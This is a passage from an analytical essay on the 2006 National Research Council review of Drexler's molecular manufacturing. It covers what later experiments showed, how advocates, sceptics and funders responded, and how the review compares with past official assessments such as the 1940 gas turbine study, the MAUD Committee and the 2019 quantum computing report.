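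But the experiment did not come close to demonstrating the error rates in *Nanosystems*, and such rates are almost impossible to verify with slow tools. To be 95 percent confident that a tool goes wrong less than once in 100 million operations, an experimenter would have to see about 300 million operations in a row without a mistake. At one operation a second, this would take nine and a half years. Researchers could therefore verify such rates only with fast tools, or with very large numbers of tools working at once.

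Self-assembly has made much larger objects than tips have. In March 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) showed that about 200 short strands of DNA could fold one long strand into shapes such as squares and five-pointed stars, a method called DNA origami. Each shape was roughly 100 nanometres across, with details of about 6 nanometres. In 2017 Grigory Tikhomirov, Philip Petersen and Lulu Qian, also at Caltech, joined origami tiles in stages to make pictures with up to 8,704 dots, including a Mona Lisa.

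The committee was right that self-assembly could go beyond simple materials and that building in stages helps with complicated objects, and DNA origami supports both points. But the designers chose where to put strands of DNA several nanometres apart, and did not control the position of each atom in a solid.

### Speed

Leigh's machine needed about 12 hours to join each amino acid, while a bacterial ribosome joins about 20 a second. The machine was about 40 billion times slower than Drexler's million operations a second. The group got a few milligrams of product by running about 10¹⁸ of the machines at once, which demonstrated Drexler's point that huge numbers of tiny machines can produce a visible amount of material.

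The fastest relevant device may be a DNA arm that Friedrich Simmel's group at the Technical University of Munich described in 2018. The 25-nanometre arm sat on a DNA origami platform, and a computer could move it between chosen positions within milliseconds by changing an electric field. Like Drexler's design, it combined a molecular arm with computer control. However, it was floppy, could position molecules only to within several nanometres, and did not join them together. Even if it had formed a bond on every move, it would have been hundreds or thousands of times slower than the arm in *Nanosystems*.

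Nobody has built a whole molecular factory, so no speed for one has been demonstrated. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing architectures report* (2023) presented several new designs for molecular machines, with an animation of each, so supporters had evidently not yet settled on what to build.

### Thermodynamic efficiency

The experiments provide the least evidence about efficiency. Measuring it requires a tool that can repeat a full cycle many times, including picking up a fresh molecule, and the tip experiments fall far short of this. If a laboratory microscope draws one kilowatt and places one atom a second, it uses about 2 × 10²¹ times the energy of a carbon–carbon bond for every atom. Most of that energy runs the pumps and electronics, so the figure is not evidence of what a small machine could achieve.

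Some indirect evidence supports Drexler's hope for bearings with very little friction. Jones accepted that clean diamond surfaces can slide easily when their atoms do not line up, and physicists at Leiden University found a similar effect with graphite in 2004. Friction almost disappeared when they rotated one layer so that its atoms no longer fitted into the gaps in the other. This evidence does not establish how much energy a machine with thousands of moving parts would lose, and the discrepancy Jones found in the estimates for diamond shows why calculating the loss is risky.

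### How the chip forecast turned out

The committee's forecast about chips is easier to check because it included a starting size and a rate of shrinkage. If the smallest feature in mass production had halved every five years from 90 nanometres in 2006, it would have reached about 5.6 nanometres in 2026.

Chip makers are behind this schedule. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began producing "2-nanometre" chips in volume in late 2025, but the name refers to a generation of technology, and no part of the printed pattern is that small. The narrowest wires in the most advanced chips are roughly 10 to 12 nanometres wide. Going from 90 nanometres to 12 in twenty years takes nearly three halvings, or one about every seven years. At this rate, industry would reach the scale of atoms in the early 2060s rather than the mid-2040s. The newest printing machines from the Dutch company ASML can draw lines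 about 8 nanometres wide, which would put the industry closer to the committee's path, but still behind it.

The committee's 2006 warning that chip makers might lose their reason to keep shrinking features seems to have held up well. Manufacturers have since put much of their effort into changing the shape of the transistor, to fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking every dimension.

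The "vast gulf" between laboratory experiments and chip factories has narrowed only a little. Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney had used Lyding's hydrogen method to place phosphorus atoms in silicon, and in 2012 it made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom. In 2025 her company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported a processor with eleven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, built with the same technique. By comparison, an advanced conventional chip has tens of billions of transistors.

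## How was the finding read, and did it change research?

The National Research Council released its report in the autumn of 2006. Advocates of molecular manufacturing were pleased with it, Richard Jones did not discuss it even when he had the chance, and federal officials largely ignored the part about Drexler. Related experiments received funding over the next decade, but the two earliest efforts, a roadmap and a British workshop, had begun before the report came out.

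### How the advocates read it

Christine Peterson, who had testified for the Foresight Institute in 2003, wrote that some advocates might have wanted more, but that the report was "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". She stressed the committee's suggestions for experiments and asked for NNI money to pay for them.

She was right that the committee wanted experiments, but her summary left out some of its caution. She wrote that engineered biological systems provide a model for future manufacturing, while the committee had written only that they "suggest the possibility of a potential model". The committee had also proposed that scientists from different fields outline proof-of-principle studies together, but it had not asked the NNI to set money aside for the studies.

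The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was more alarmed by the report. According to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Report Creates Urgency for Preparation* (2006), the center expected the report to speed up research and warned of "catastrophic results" if nobody prepared. It thought the committee's conclusions should create "a new level of urgency".

The report offers little support for this reading, since the committee gave no date for molecular manufacturing and did not discuss its dangers. Even if nobody can rule out a dangerous technology, the case for preparing for it needs some estimate of how likely it is and how soon it might arrive. The center had its own estimate, though Jones complained in Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology in the UK* that its founders simply asserted that desktop factories could arrive in 10 to 15 years. Anyone who already believed that would be worried when an official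 committee did not dispute it.

Drexler gave his reading of the finding in a January 2010 blog post, and The New Atlantis reprinted his summary. He wrote that the committee had found his analysis of the physics consistent with accepted science and thought only experiments could answer the critical questions. He added that research in this direction "deserves support". Keiper thought the summary was fair.

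Most of what Drexler's post said about the report is accurate. The committee did not fault the physics, and it complained about the lack of experiments. But Drexler also claimed the committee had found that his analysis "addresses the major technical questions", which goes too far. The committee had objected that he had no plan for making the first tools, and that is surely a major technical question. It also supported funding for investigators who could produce demonstrations, which is narrower than support for the whole line of research. Drexler conceded that the report's tone was sceptical and that a quick skim could leave a negative impression.

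Drexler later made a more serious complaint. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* includes notes of an October 2014 conversation in which he said that there had been pressure to prevent the study, and then pressure on the committee to reach a negative conclusion. He also said that the recommendation to fund research had disappeared from the executive summary.

The notes do not include the name of anyone who applied the pressure. The NanoBusiness Alliance had lobbied Senate staff about the bill, and NNI officials had advised the committee at its workshop not to address distant possibilities. These actions give the claim some support, but neither was an attempt to dictate a negative answer.

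Drexler's complaint about the summary is easier to check, and it was about half right. The summary still called experiments "appropriate", but it left out the advice about funding and all three of the committee's suggestions for moving the field forward. It also changed the reason for doing the experiments, from reaching the goal of better manufacturing systems, as in chapter 5, to "better characterize the potential" of such systems. An advocate could therefore accurately quote the chapter as a call to start building, while a sceptic could accurately quote the summary as a call to find out whether building was worthwhile.

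### Sceptics and officials

Sceptics could find plenty in the report to support their view. The committee called the step from single reactions to manufacturing "a daunting task" and claimed that most researchers in the field shared its caution. Jones was the obvious person to make the sceptical case, but he had already asked for much the same thing as the committee, complaining in Soft Machines in December 2005 that the field had been "dominated by simulation for too long".

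When Keiper wrote about the report in January 2010, Jones replied with a long comment but did not discuss the finding. He disputed the story that Drexler's vision had launched the NNI and that chemists and materials scientists had then hijacked it. He also wrote that scientists had done a lot of chemistry with scanning tunnelling microscopes since Eigler's first experiments, "no doubt some of it funded by the much-maligned NNI", and that this work had proved harder and less useful than people expected.

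In 2014 Jones told GiveWell that he still saw no route from soft machines to hard ones but could not rule one out on specific technical grounds. This is close to the committee's position.

In his 2010 post, Drexler wrote that he had seen no federal document that acknowledged the committee's conclusions about molecular manufacturing. He knew of one that quoted them, an assessment by the National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel, which advised the government on the NNI, but he said the panel had edited the quotation so that the advice seemed to be about self-assembly.

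Drexler had an obvious interest in this, but the mistake would have been easy to make. The committee titled the whole chapter "Molecular Self-Assembly", the term in the Act, and repeated it in the heading of the relevant part of the summary. An official who looked up the answer to Congress's question would first have found a "yes" about self-assembly.

### Did federal money follow?

Keiper argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in January 2010 that none of the government's nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of research, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the committee wanted. He was right that the NNI had no programme for molecular manufacturing, but his claim about experiments was too sweeping. There was the microscope chemistry that Jones mentioned, and the Defense Department's DARPA had begun funding work on building small structures with scanning probe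 tips. Zyvex, whose vice president John Randall had spoken at the committee's workshop, led one of the groups DARPA funded.

The report probably did not cause the DARPA work. The agency was already known for backing risky ideas, as Requicha had told the committee, and Zyvex had been pursuing atomically precise construction for years.

In 2014, Adam Marblestone, an MIT researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, saw no focused effort toward molecular manufacturing, but many academic projects that improved chemists' control over molecules for other reasons, according to notes that GiveWell published. He also doubted that a central programme would have been better, because it might have stifled unplanned discoveries such as DNA origami.

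The organisations that focused on molecular manufacturing had very little money. The Foresight Institute took in $814,135 in 2013, and Jacobstein's Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in $2,194. The federal budget for 2015 provided more than $1.5 billion for the NNI.

### The 2007 roadmap

The *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* was the effort that best matched the committee's suggestions. Battelle, a non-profit research organisation that helps to run several national laboratories, led the project with the Foresight Institute. Sun Microsystems, Zyvex and the Waitt Family Foundation were also sponsors. Somewhereville's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) describes the roadmap's launch at a conference that autumn, which Chris Phoenix reported live on his blog.

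The Foresight Institute listed more than 70 participants, over 30 of whom worked at the Brookhaven, Idaho, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. Drexler, Freitas and Jacobstein took part, but so did Jones. Leading researchers on DNA structures, including Paul Rothemund and Nadrian Seeman, also took part. The committee had said the field needed this sort of mixed group.

Foresight and Battelle announced the roadmap project in 2005, more than a year before the committee's report came out, so the report cannot have been the reason they started it. The report may have affected what the participants wrote, and Drexler, the project's lead technical consultant, presented the roadmap as a response to the committee.

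The roadmap also had "little visible impact", as Drexler told GiveWell in 2014. He suggested that it had the wrong sponsors, lacked influential participants, made diffuse recommendations and received too little promotion. It had a lot of competition too, and Jones had heard at a London seminar in 2006 that there were already 76 nanotechnology roadmaps.

### The British workshop

Britain came closest to funding research on the question that the US Congress had dropped. In the summer of 2006 Jones announced that he would direct an "Ideas Factory" on "matter compilation via molecular manufacturing", to be held by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds academic research in Britain. The formal call dropped "molecular manufacturing" from the title here too, but the new theme kept the original question in other words. Soft Machines' *Software control of matter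 at the atomic and molecular scale* credits that theme to Philip Moriarty. Participants had to look for a device or scheme that could arrange atoms or molecules according to an "arbitrary, user-defined blueprint".

EPSRC chose 20 to 30 people from different disciplines, put them in a hotel outside Southampton for a week in January 2007, and set aside £1.5 million (nearly $3 million) for their proposals. Van Noorden (2007) quoted an EPSRC official who said that scientists saw the ordinary grant system as risk-averse. Requicha made the same complaint about the NNI.

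Three projects won funding until 2010. In one, researchers planned to assemble molecules and tiny building blocks into prototype devices. In another, the Matter Compiler, computer scientists and chemists worked on software to direct such assembly, according to Soft Machines' *New projects for the Software Control of Matter*.

Two of the leading sceptics about *Nanosystems* had therefore helped to obtain public money to study its central question, and they were no surer of the answer than the American committee. When journalists asked Jones whether software control of matter was possible, he wrote in Soft Machines' *It's all about metamaterials* that he did not know, and that there would be no point in holding the workshop if the answer were clear. EPSRC could fund research on the question, whereas the National Research Council could only recommend that others do so.

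The Foresight Institute reported the projects under a headline about "U.S. nanoenvy". KurzweilAI's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotechnology Policy Gap* (2007) repeated the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's claim that the workshop had produced "breakthrough results" that brought the nanofactory closer, though the results at that point were three research proposals.

Jones announced the workshop before the National Research Council released its report, so it was not a response to the committee's advice.

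### The Department of Energy

By the 2010s Drexler had begun to call his proposal "atomically precise manufacturing". He gave the keynote at a workshop on the subject held by the Department of Energy's advanced manufacturing office on 5 August 2015. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, described the approach as "molecular additive manufacturing", a kind of 3D printing with molecules. He argued that a machine able to position molecules under program control would let researchers run experiments quickly and could work with a growing range of chemistry and components. This proposal was more modest than the desktop factory in the animation he had shown the committee ten years earlier, and it gave researchers a reason to build early machines whether or not they led to such a factory.

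The office later had its own programme in the field, and the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Machines* (2021) lists a talk about it. The document also lists talks about the National Science Foundation's materials research division and ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky research. Officials were at least willing to discuss their programmes with Drexler's old institute, but one programme in one office was far less than the focused project that Foresight had asked Congress for in 2003.

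Of these efforts, the Department of Energy's workshop is the one the report is most likely to have helped, if only because the workshop came afterwards. An official who wanted to invite Drexler could point out that a National Research Council committee had taken him seriously. But in the nine years between the report and the workshop, researchers had made great progress with DNA and proteins. The roadmap had also involved dozens of people from the department's own laboratories. Either could explain the workshop at least as well as the report does.

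### Later reviews of the NNI

The Act ordered a "one-time study" of self-assembly as part of the first review, so later committees had no instruction to return to the subject. But the 2006 finding included the words "at this time", so its forecast needed to be checked again.

Later reviewers of the NNI had other priorities. The National Academies' 2016 review committee discussed manufacturing, but in the NNI's usual sense of making nanoscale materials and devices and putting them into products. In 2020 the National Academies recommended restructuring the NNI to align it with national priorities, move technology to market, strengthen infrastructure and train more people. By 2025 the programme's survival was in question, and the National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* urged Congress to renew it and turn it into a "National Nanotechnology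 Infrastructure".

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy later took up the finding while looking for neglected risks of global catastrophe. In June 2015, when it was still working closely with the charity evaluator GiveWell, it published a short assessment of atomically precise manufacturing. Nick Beckstead prepared the assessment and disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He relied mainly on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone, and did not try to judge the technical arguments himself.

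The assessment used the 2006 report chiefly as evidence on feasibility. Beckstead wrote that the committee was inconclusive, had identified no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations, and did not regard those calculations as a reliable basis for prediction. This was accurate, but he also wrote that the committee had found Drexler's work hard to evaluate because it lay outside mainstream science and engineering. The committee's actual reason was the lack of experimental demonstrations. The difference matters to a foundation, which can fund experiments but can do little to change what a discipline counts as mainstream.

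He compared the report with a 2004 study by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, which had dismissed molecular manufacturing and repeated Smalley's argument about fingers. He noted that the British criticism seemed aimed at self-replicating assemblers that could make anything, so it might not apply to Drexler's factories. The people he interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. They disagreed more about timing: Drexler and Phoenix thought it might take about ten years with enough money and agreement on a route, while the other three thought it would take longer.

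The committee had not covered the risks of molecular manufacturing, so Beckstead used other sources for them. He was mainly concerned that factories able to copy themselves could produce weapons cheaply and in huge numbers, including new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. He concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. The people he consulted thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss the warning signs, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

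Beckstead did not recommend a grant. His list of things a philanthropist might do began with meetings and research to establish whether the technology was feasible, which was what the House had wanted from the National Academy of Sciences in 2003. The list also included paying for development, and Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. Beckstead was unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good.

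## Can an official committee judge a technology that does not yet exist?

The 2006 committee's vagueness would be easier to excuse if no official body could have done better. Four others have tried something similar: a US National Academy of Sciences committee on gas turbines for aircraft in 1940, Britain's MAUD Committee on the atomic bomb in 1941, two British academies on molecular manufacturing itself in 2004, and the US National Academies on quantum computers in 2019. The 1940 verdict was badly wrong, but MAUD's was right and helped to start the Manhattan Project, even though most of its figures were wrong.

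### The engine that was too heavy to fly

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor. In a jet engine, the gas then shoots out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward. By the late 1930s a few companies were building gas turbines for power stations, where weight hardly matters.

The US Navy asked the Academy about gas turbines for ships, and the committee dealt with aircraft only in passing. In the passage historians usually quote from its June 1940 report, the committee estimated that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower. Piston engines then in use weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower, and the committee thought getting close to this was "beyond the realm of possibility with existing materials".

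Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* quotes the engineer Vladimir Pavlecka, who believed in the jet engine when almost nobody else in America did. He recalled that even the chief engineer of Brown Boveri, the Swiss company that led the world in gas turbines, didn't believe one could ever be light enough to fly.

In March 1937 the German physicist Hans von Ohain ran a demonstration jet engine with 550 pounds of thrust, which he and three assistants had built in eleven months. A German aircraft flew on one of his later engines in August 1939, more than nine months before the committee reported. The Germans kept the flight secret, so the committee could not have known about it.

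The size of the mistake became clear in May 1941, when Frank Whittle's jet engine flew in Britain. It weighed roughly 600 pounds and produced about 850 pounds of thrust. At 340 miles an hour, that thrust is equivalent to about 770 horsepower, so the engine weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower. The committee's estimate was at least 16 times too high. It had probably worked from industrial turbines, whose designers had no reason to save weight. It also measured engines in pounds per horsepower, which suits engines that turn a shaft. A jet engine has no propeller to turn, and the power it delivers rises with the aircraft's speed.

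The Academy's verdict seems to have done little damage. Within a year the US government had a committee on jet propulsion, and the first American jet flew in October 1942 with engines that General Electric had developed from Whittle's. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012), the Army Air Corps kept the big piston-engine makers out of this work because it thought they were too busy with war production. American engineers were already behind the Germans and the British before the Academy reported.

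### The uranium bomb

The MAUD Committee had much better evidence. It grew out of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), written by two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham. The memorandum explained why the obvious designs for a uranium bomb would fail. Ordinary uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes them more effective, but each one then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit another nucleus, far too long for a powerful explosion.

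Frisch and Peierls proposed to separate out the rare isotope uranium-235 and use fast neutrons, which would hit another nucleus within a few billionths of a second. The lump of metal would have to be large enough that most neutrons hit a nucleus before they escaped through the surface. On average, a neutron travels λ = 1/(nσ) before it causes a fission, where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area of each nucleus. They guessed that σ was 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which made λ about 2.6 centimetres and the critical mass, the smallest amount that would explode, only about 600 grams. The critical mass depends on the cube of λ, so if σ were half as large, the bomb would need eight times as much uranium.

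Whether the bomb was possible therefore depended heavily on a number that physicists could measure. British laboratories spent more than a year on the measurements and on ways to separate the isotope. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported on the experiments, the size of the bomb, the damage it would do, the separation plant and the cost. In a passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, the members admitted that they had started "with more skepticism than belief" but had become convinced as they went on. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

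Britain's MAUD Committee was right in 1941 that an atomic bomb would work, but it expected the bomb to need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, which could be ready by the end of 1943. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and was ready in 1945. The committee expected a separation plant to cost £5 million, or about $20 million, but the United States spent more than a billion dollars on its plants at Oak Ridge.

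These errors did not spoil the conclusion because the committee had a wide margin. A heavy bomber could carry several tonnes, so it could still have delivered the bomb if the critical mass had been a hundred times larger, though the uranium would have cost far more. Drexler argued for molecular manufacturing in much the same way. But physicists had observed uranium nuclei splitting and could measure how readily they did so, while nobody had run Drexler's reactions.

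The American response came close to testing how the question put to a committee affects its answer. Another Academy committee had been studying uranium since the spring of 1941. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the committee's July report disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research. A draft of the MAUD report reached him a few days later. Bush then asked the Academy for another review. This time, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, he told the physicist Arthur Compton to address critical mass and destructive power.

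In its report of 6 November, Compton's committee (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) considered only how likely an explosive reaction in uranium-235 was to work, how destructive it would be and how long it would take to develop. The committee thought that an all-out effort could produce bombs within three or four years, which proved almost exactly right. It put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms, a wide range, but a bomber could have carried any mass within it.

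Bush's narrower question surely helped Compton's group, but so did the British results and several more months of American measurements.

### Britain's report on nanotechnology

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology as a whole, including the state of the science, its possible future uses, and whether it raised new problems of health, safety, ethics or regulation. Newspapers had reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, so the academies could hardly avoid discussing self-replicating machines, but these were a small part of the study.

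The academies reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They had seen nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry in building them. They also repeated Smalley's objection about fingers.

This answer could have helped a regulator decide whether to write rules for replicators that year. It was much less helpful on whether molecular manufacturing could work, because an idea with hardly any funding produces few papers whether it is right or wrong. Within a fortnight, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took a more careful view. It said that visions of grey goo were "probably wide of the mark" but that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits, and that scientists should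 be asking how best to achieve it. Less than three years later, EPSRC paid British scientists to work on a version of that question.

The academies recommended that the government commission independent reviews of what came of their work after two years and after five. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, carried out the first in 2007 and concentrated on whether ministers had paid for enough research into the safety of nanoparticles. *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), published by the Responsible Nano Forum on the report's fifth anniversary, collected reflections on it by people including Richard Jones. The academies had not set a test for molecular manufacturing, however, so people looking back had nothing to check on that subject.

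### Quantum computers

The most recent case, a study of quantum computing, is most like the 2006 review because it came from the same institution and its committee also declined to give a date. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and a large enough machine could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, paid for the study. According to the National Academies, its questions covered the technical risks, "realistic timelines" for a useful machine, the future of encryption, and the costs and benefits for national security.

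Thirteen people wrote the National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019), and most of them worked on quantum computing, encryption or chip design. John Martinis worked on quantum hardware at Google, and Krysta Svore worked at Microsoft, which was also trying to build a quantum computer. The committee knew its subject far better than the 2006 committee knew scanning probes, though some members had a stake in the answer. It used no classified information and warned that secret research might have changed its assessment.

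Unlike the 2006 committee, the quantum computing committee had working machines to study. The largest with a published error rate had 20 qubits, and about 5 percent of its two-qubit operations went wrong. A machine that could break common encryption would need about 1.6 million qubits and an error rate of about 0.01 percent. That is roughly 16 doublings from the 24 qubits the committee took as the state of the art, and nine halvings of the error rate.

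The committee would not turn these figures into a date. It wrote in its summary that prediction "can be attempted" when the product is an extrapolation of existing devices over a few orders of magnitude, and this gap was more than five orders of magnitude in size alone. Any date would also depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. The machine would arrive in about 2034 if the number of qubits doubled every year, as it may have begun to do after 2016, but in about 2050 if the number doubled every two years, which was still faster than the longer-term record. Neither estimate includes time for unforeseen obstacles.

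The same rule supports the 2006 committee's refusal to predict. Drexler's factory would need some 14 trillion tools where researchers had one, and each would have to work about a million times faster. But the quantum committee gave its readers a good deal more to use:

- **A judgment in principle.** The chair, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, told reporters that the committee saw no fundamental reason why a large quantum computer couldn't be built, as GeekWire reported.
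- **A limit on the date.** The committee found it "highly unexpected" that anyone would break the standard RSA 2048 encryption within a decade. Managers of other huge engineering projects had told the members that such projects take 8 to 10 years from a finished design, and nobody had published a design.
- **Measures of progress.** Observers could track how long it took to double the number of qubits at a fixed error rate. Once error correction worked, they could count logical qubits, which are groups of physical qubits that act together as one reliable qubit.
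- **Milestones.** The committee expected a machine to beat every conventional computer at some task, useful or not, by the early 2020s. It expected working error correction at about the same time. It warned that funding would probably suffer if nobody found a commercial use by the middle or end of the decade.

The committee also gave advice that didn't depend on knowing when a quantum computer would be able to break current encryption. Michele Mosca, one of its members, is known for a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to new encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. If x + y is greater than z, someone can store today's messages and read them while they still matter. The committee noted that replacing web standards takes more than a decade and that some secrets need to last 30 years. On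 those figures, the switch should begin at once unless such a computer is more than 40 years away. The committee therefore recommended new encryption as a priority.

Several of these statements can now be checked. In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit machine had passed the first milestone, in an experiment led by Martinis. IBM replied that a conventional supercomputer could do the same task in days. The committee had warned that this milestone would be a moving target. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption. That December Google reported an error-corrected qubit whose error rate roughly halved each time the researchers enlarged it.

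The markers are also slightly out of date. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million qubits with an error rate of 0.1 percent could break RSA 2048. That error rate is about ten times the one the committee had thought necessary. The improvement came from better algorithms and error correction, so anyone who watched only the hardware would have missed it.

### Questions that science cannot answer

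Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named the difficulty that all these committees faced. In a 1972 essay he used the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. The question is scientific, but Weinberg reported that answering it by experiment with 95 percent confidence would take about 8 billion mice, more than anyone could keep.

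He gave the odds of a very rare reactor accident as another example. He also included much of engineering, because engineers often have to commit to a large project before they know everything about how it will behave.

Some parts of the House's question about molecular manufacturing were trans-scientific, meaning that they could be stated in scientific terms but science could not answer them. A laboratory with a good enough tip could find out whether a tool can pull a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Drexler's error rate of one in 10¹⁵ is impractical to test, because a tool working at one operation a second would need about 95 million years to confirm it. Nobody can know what a whole factory would cost to run until someone has built a good part of one.

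Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins. The 2006 committee didn't do this. It listed four quantities as unpredictable, grouping the range of possible reactions, which chemists can investigate one at a time, with eventual speeds and error rates that nobody could have tested in 2006.

One weakness of his distinction is that the boundary moves. A trillion fast tools could check Drexler's error rate in under an hour. The critical mass of uranium-235 was not a question until scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and less than three years later Compton's group could put limits on it. Whether a question is trans-scientific depends partly on the instruments people have at the time, and a committee that forgets this may use the word as a reason to stop asking.

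### Judges and cross-examination

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory in Massachusetts, thought that the trouble lay in the way committees work. Members meet in private and look for words that all of them can sign. He wanted experts who disagreed to argue in public before neutral judges. He first published the idea in 1967, and people came to call it the science court. In 1976 a presidential advisory group had a task force working on it, and Physics Today (1976) described the procedure:

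1. An agency that needs to make a policy decision sponsors and pays for the inquiry.
2. Advocates for the opposing scientific views agree on the question and choose the judges, who are scientists from outside the disputed field.
3. The judges and advocates go through each side's claimed facts until only the essential disagreements remain.
4. Witnesses testify, and the advocates cross-examine them.
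5. The judges report what they regard as the scientific facts. They leave the policy to the agency.

The judges' conclusions would stand only until new evidence appeared. According to *Proposed Science Court*, a law review article that defends the idea against its critics, the outcome would be a statement of what was known and unknown about the issue.

Drexler took up the proposal in *Engines of Creation*, calling his version "fact forums". Opposing experts would state their main claims, answer each other before a referee and work towards a list of points that both sides accepted. A technical panel would give its opinion on the points still in dispute. He hoped these forums would help the public judge powerful new technologies, including his own. After he called for an independent review in 2003, the NRC used an ordinary committee.

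A forum would have suited Drexler's dispute with Smalley. In an exchange of letters, Smalley could write that enzymes work only in water without having to defend the claim to a chemist who knew better. A cross-examiner could have asked Smalley which reactions were on his "very short list", and asked Drexler which reaction he was surest of and how he knew.

Philip Moriarty and Chris Phoenix did something like this in their correspondence, though without a judge, and they went into far more detail than the 2006 committee did.

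The record of actual trials is thin. Physics Today reported in May 1976 that the task force had not yet picked an issue for a trial run. The following year the governor of Minnesota, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court on a high-voltage power line that farmers were trying to stop. The farmers wanted it to consider why the line had to cross their land as well as whether it endangered health. The two sides never agreed on the questions, and the court never met. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks 1980) looked back on the idea only four years after the task force published its plan.

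The US Food and Drug Administration came closer that year, when it appointed a board of three outside scientists to hold a public hearing on the sweetener aspartame. The board rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage. It also found that existing studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and it recommended against approval until more tests were done. This was the kind of clear, specific answer Kantrowitz wanted, but the agency's commissioner disagreed about the tumours, overruled the board and approved aspartame in 1981. In the 1980s Kantrowitz ran experimental adversarial hearings at Dartmouth College on President Reagan's missile defence plan. These were academic exercises, and no agency was waiting for the results.

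Critics made several objections to the science court. The most serious is that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values, because someone has to choose which facts the court considers. The Minnesota farmers understood this. Another objection is that advocates try to win, so a skilled debater may beat a better scientist. Judges from outside the field may also miss a mistake that a specialist would notice, which would be a danger in a dispute about quantum chemistry. And the public might treat a provisional finding as final because it came from a "court".

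Cross-examining experts on a technology that doesn't exist yet can reveal that an experiment is missing, but it can't supply the result. In 2005 neither Drexler nor Eigler could have given a judge a measured error rate for mechanosynthesis. A forum would probably have made the disagreement much clearer but left the answer just as uncertain. It would have added little cost, since Congress was already paying for a workshop that both men attended.

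### What makes a verdict informative

A verdict is informative if the committee would probably have reached a different one had the facts been different. Suppose you think a new technology has a 50 percent chance of working. If committees reply "nobody can predict this" nine times out of ten whether the technology works or not, that reply should not change your estimate. If they give it for 60 percent of the technologies that work and 90 percent of those that don't, it should lower your estimate to 40 percent. An informative verdict can still be wrong, as the one on aircraft engines was.

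Five features seem likely to help: a bounded question, one decisive and measurable quantity, findings that state their conditions, named markers of progress, and a plan to revisit the subject. The cases differ widely in which of these they have.

| | Gas turbines, 1940 | MAUD, 1941 | British academies, 2004 | NRC, 2006 | Quantum computers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded question | For ships; aircraft were an aside | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
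| Decisive quantity | Weight per horsepower | Critical mass | None | Four, without thresholds | Number of qubits and their error rate |
| Conditional findings | "With existing materials" | Date assumed no unforeseen difficulty | Little on molecular manufacturing | Chip forecast and funding advice | Progress depends on commercial success |
| Named markers | None | None | None | None | Yes |
| Planned return | None | None | After two and five years | None | None, but anyone can update the measures |
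| Result so far | Wrong | Right, with wrong figures | Untested | Untested | First milestones reached roughly on time |

Asking a bounded question has the best support, because Bush got a more useful report from the Academy after he narrowed its task. But to be useful, the question must also be one whose answer the experts don't already know. Congress's question about self-assembly was narrow enough, and the 2006 committee could answer the easy half of it by citing membranes and quenched steel.

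A decisive quantity needs a threshold based on the machine's purpose. MAUD, for example, could compare the critical mass with the weight an aircraft could lift. The 2006 committee set no threshold for error rates, although it could have taken one from Drexler's minimal assembler. The quantity must also come from a measurement or a sound design. The 1940 committee chose a sensible quantity and threshold but estimated the quantity from the wrong kind of machine.

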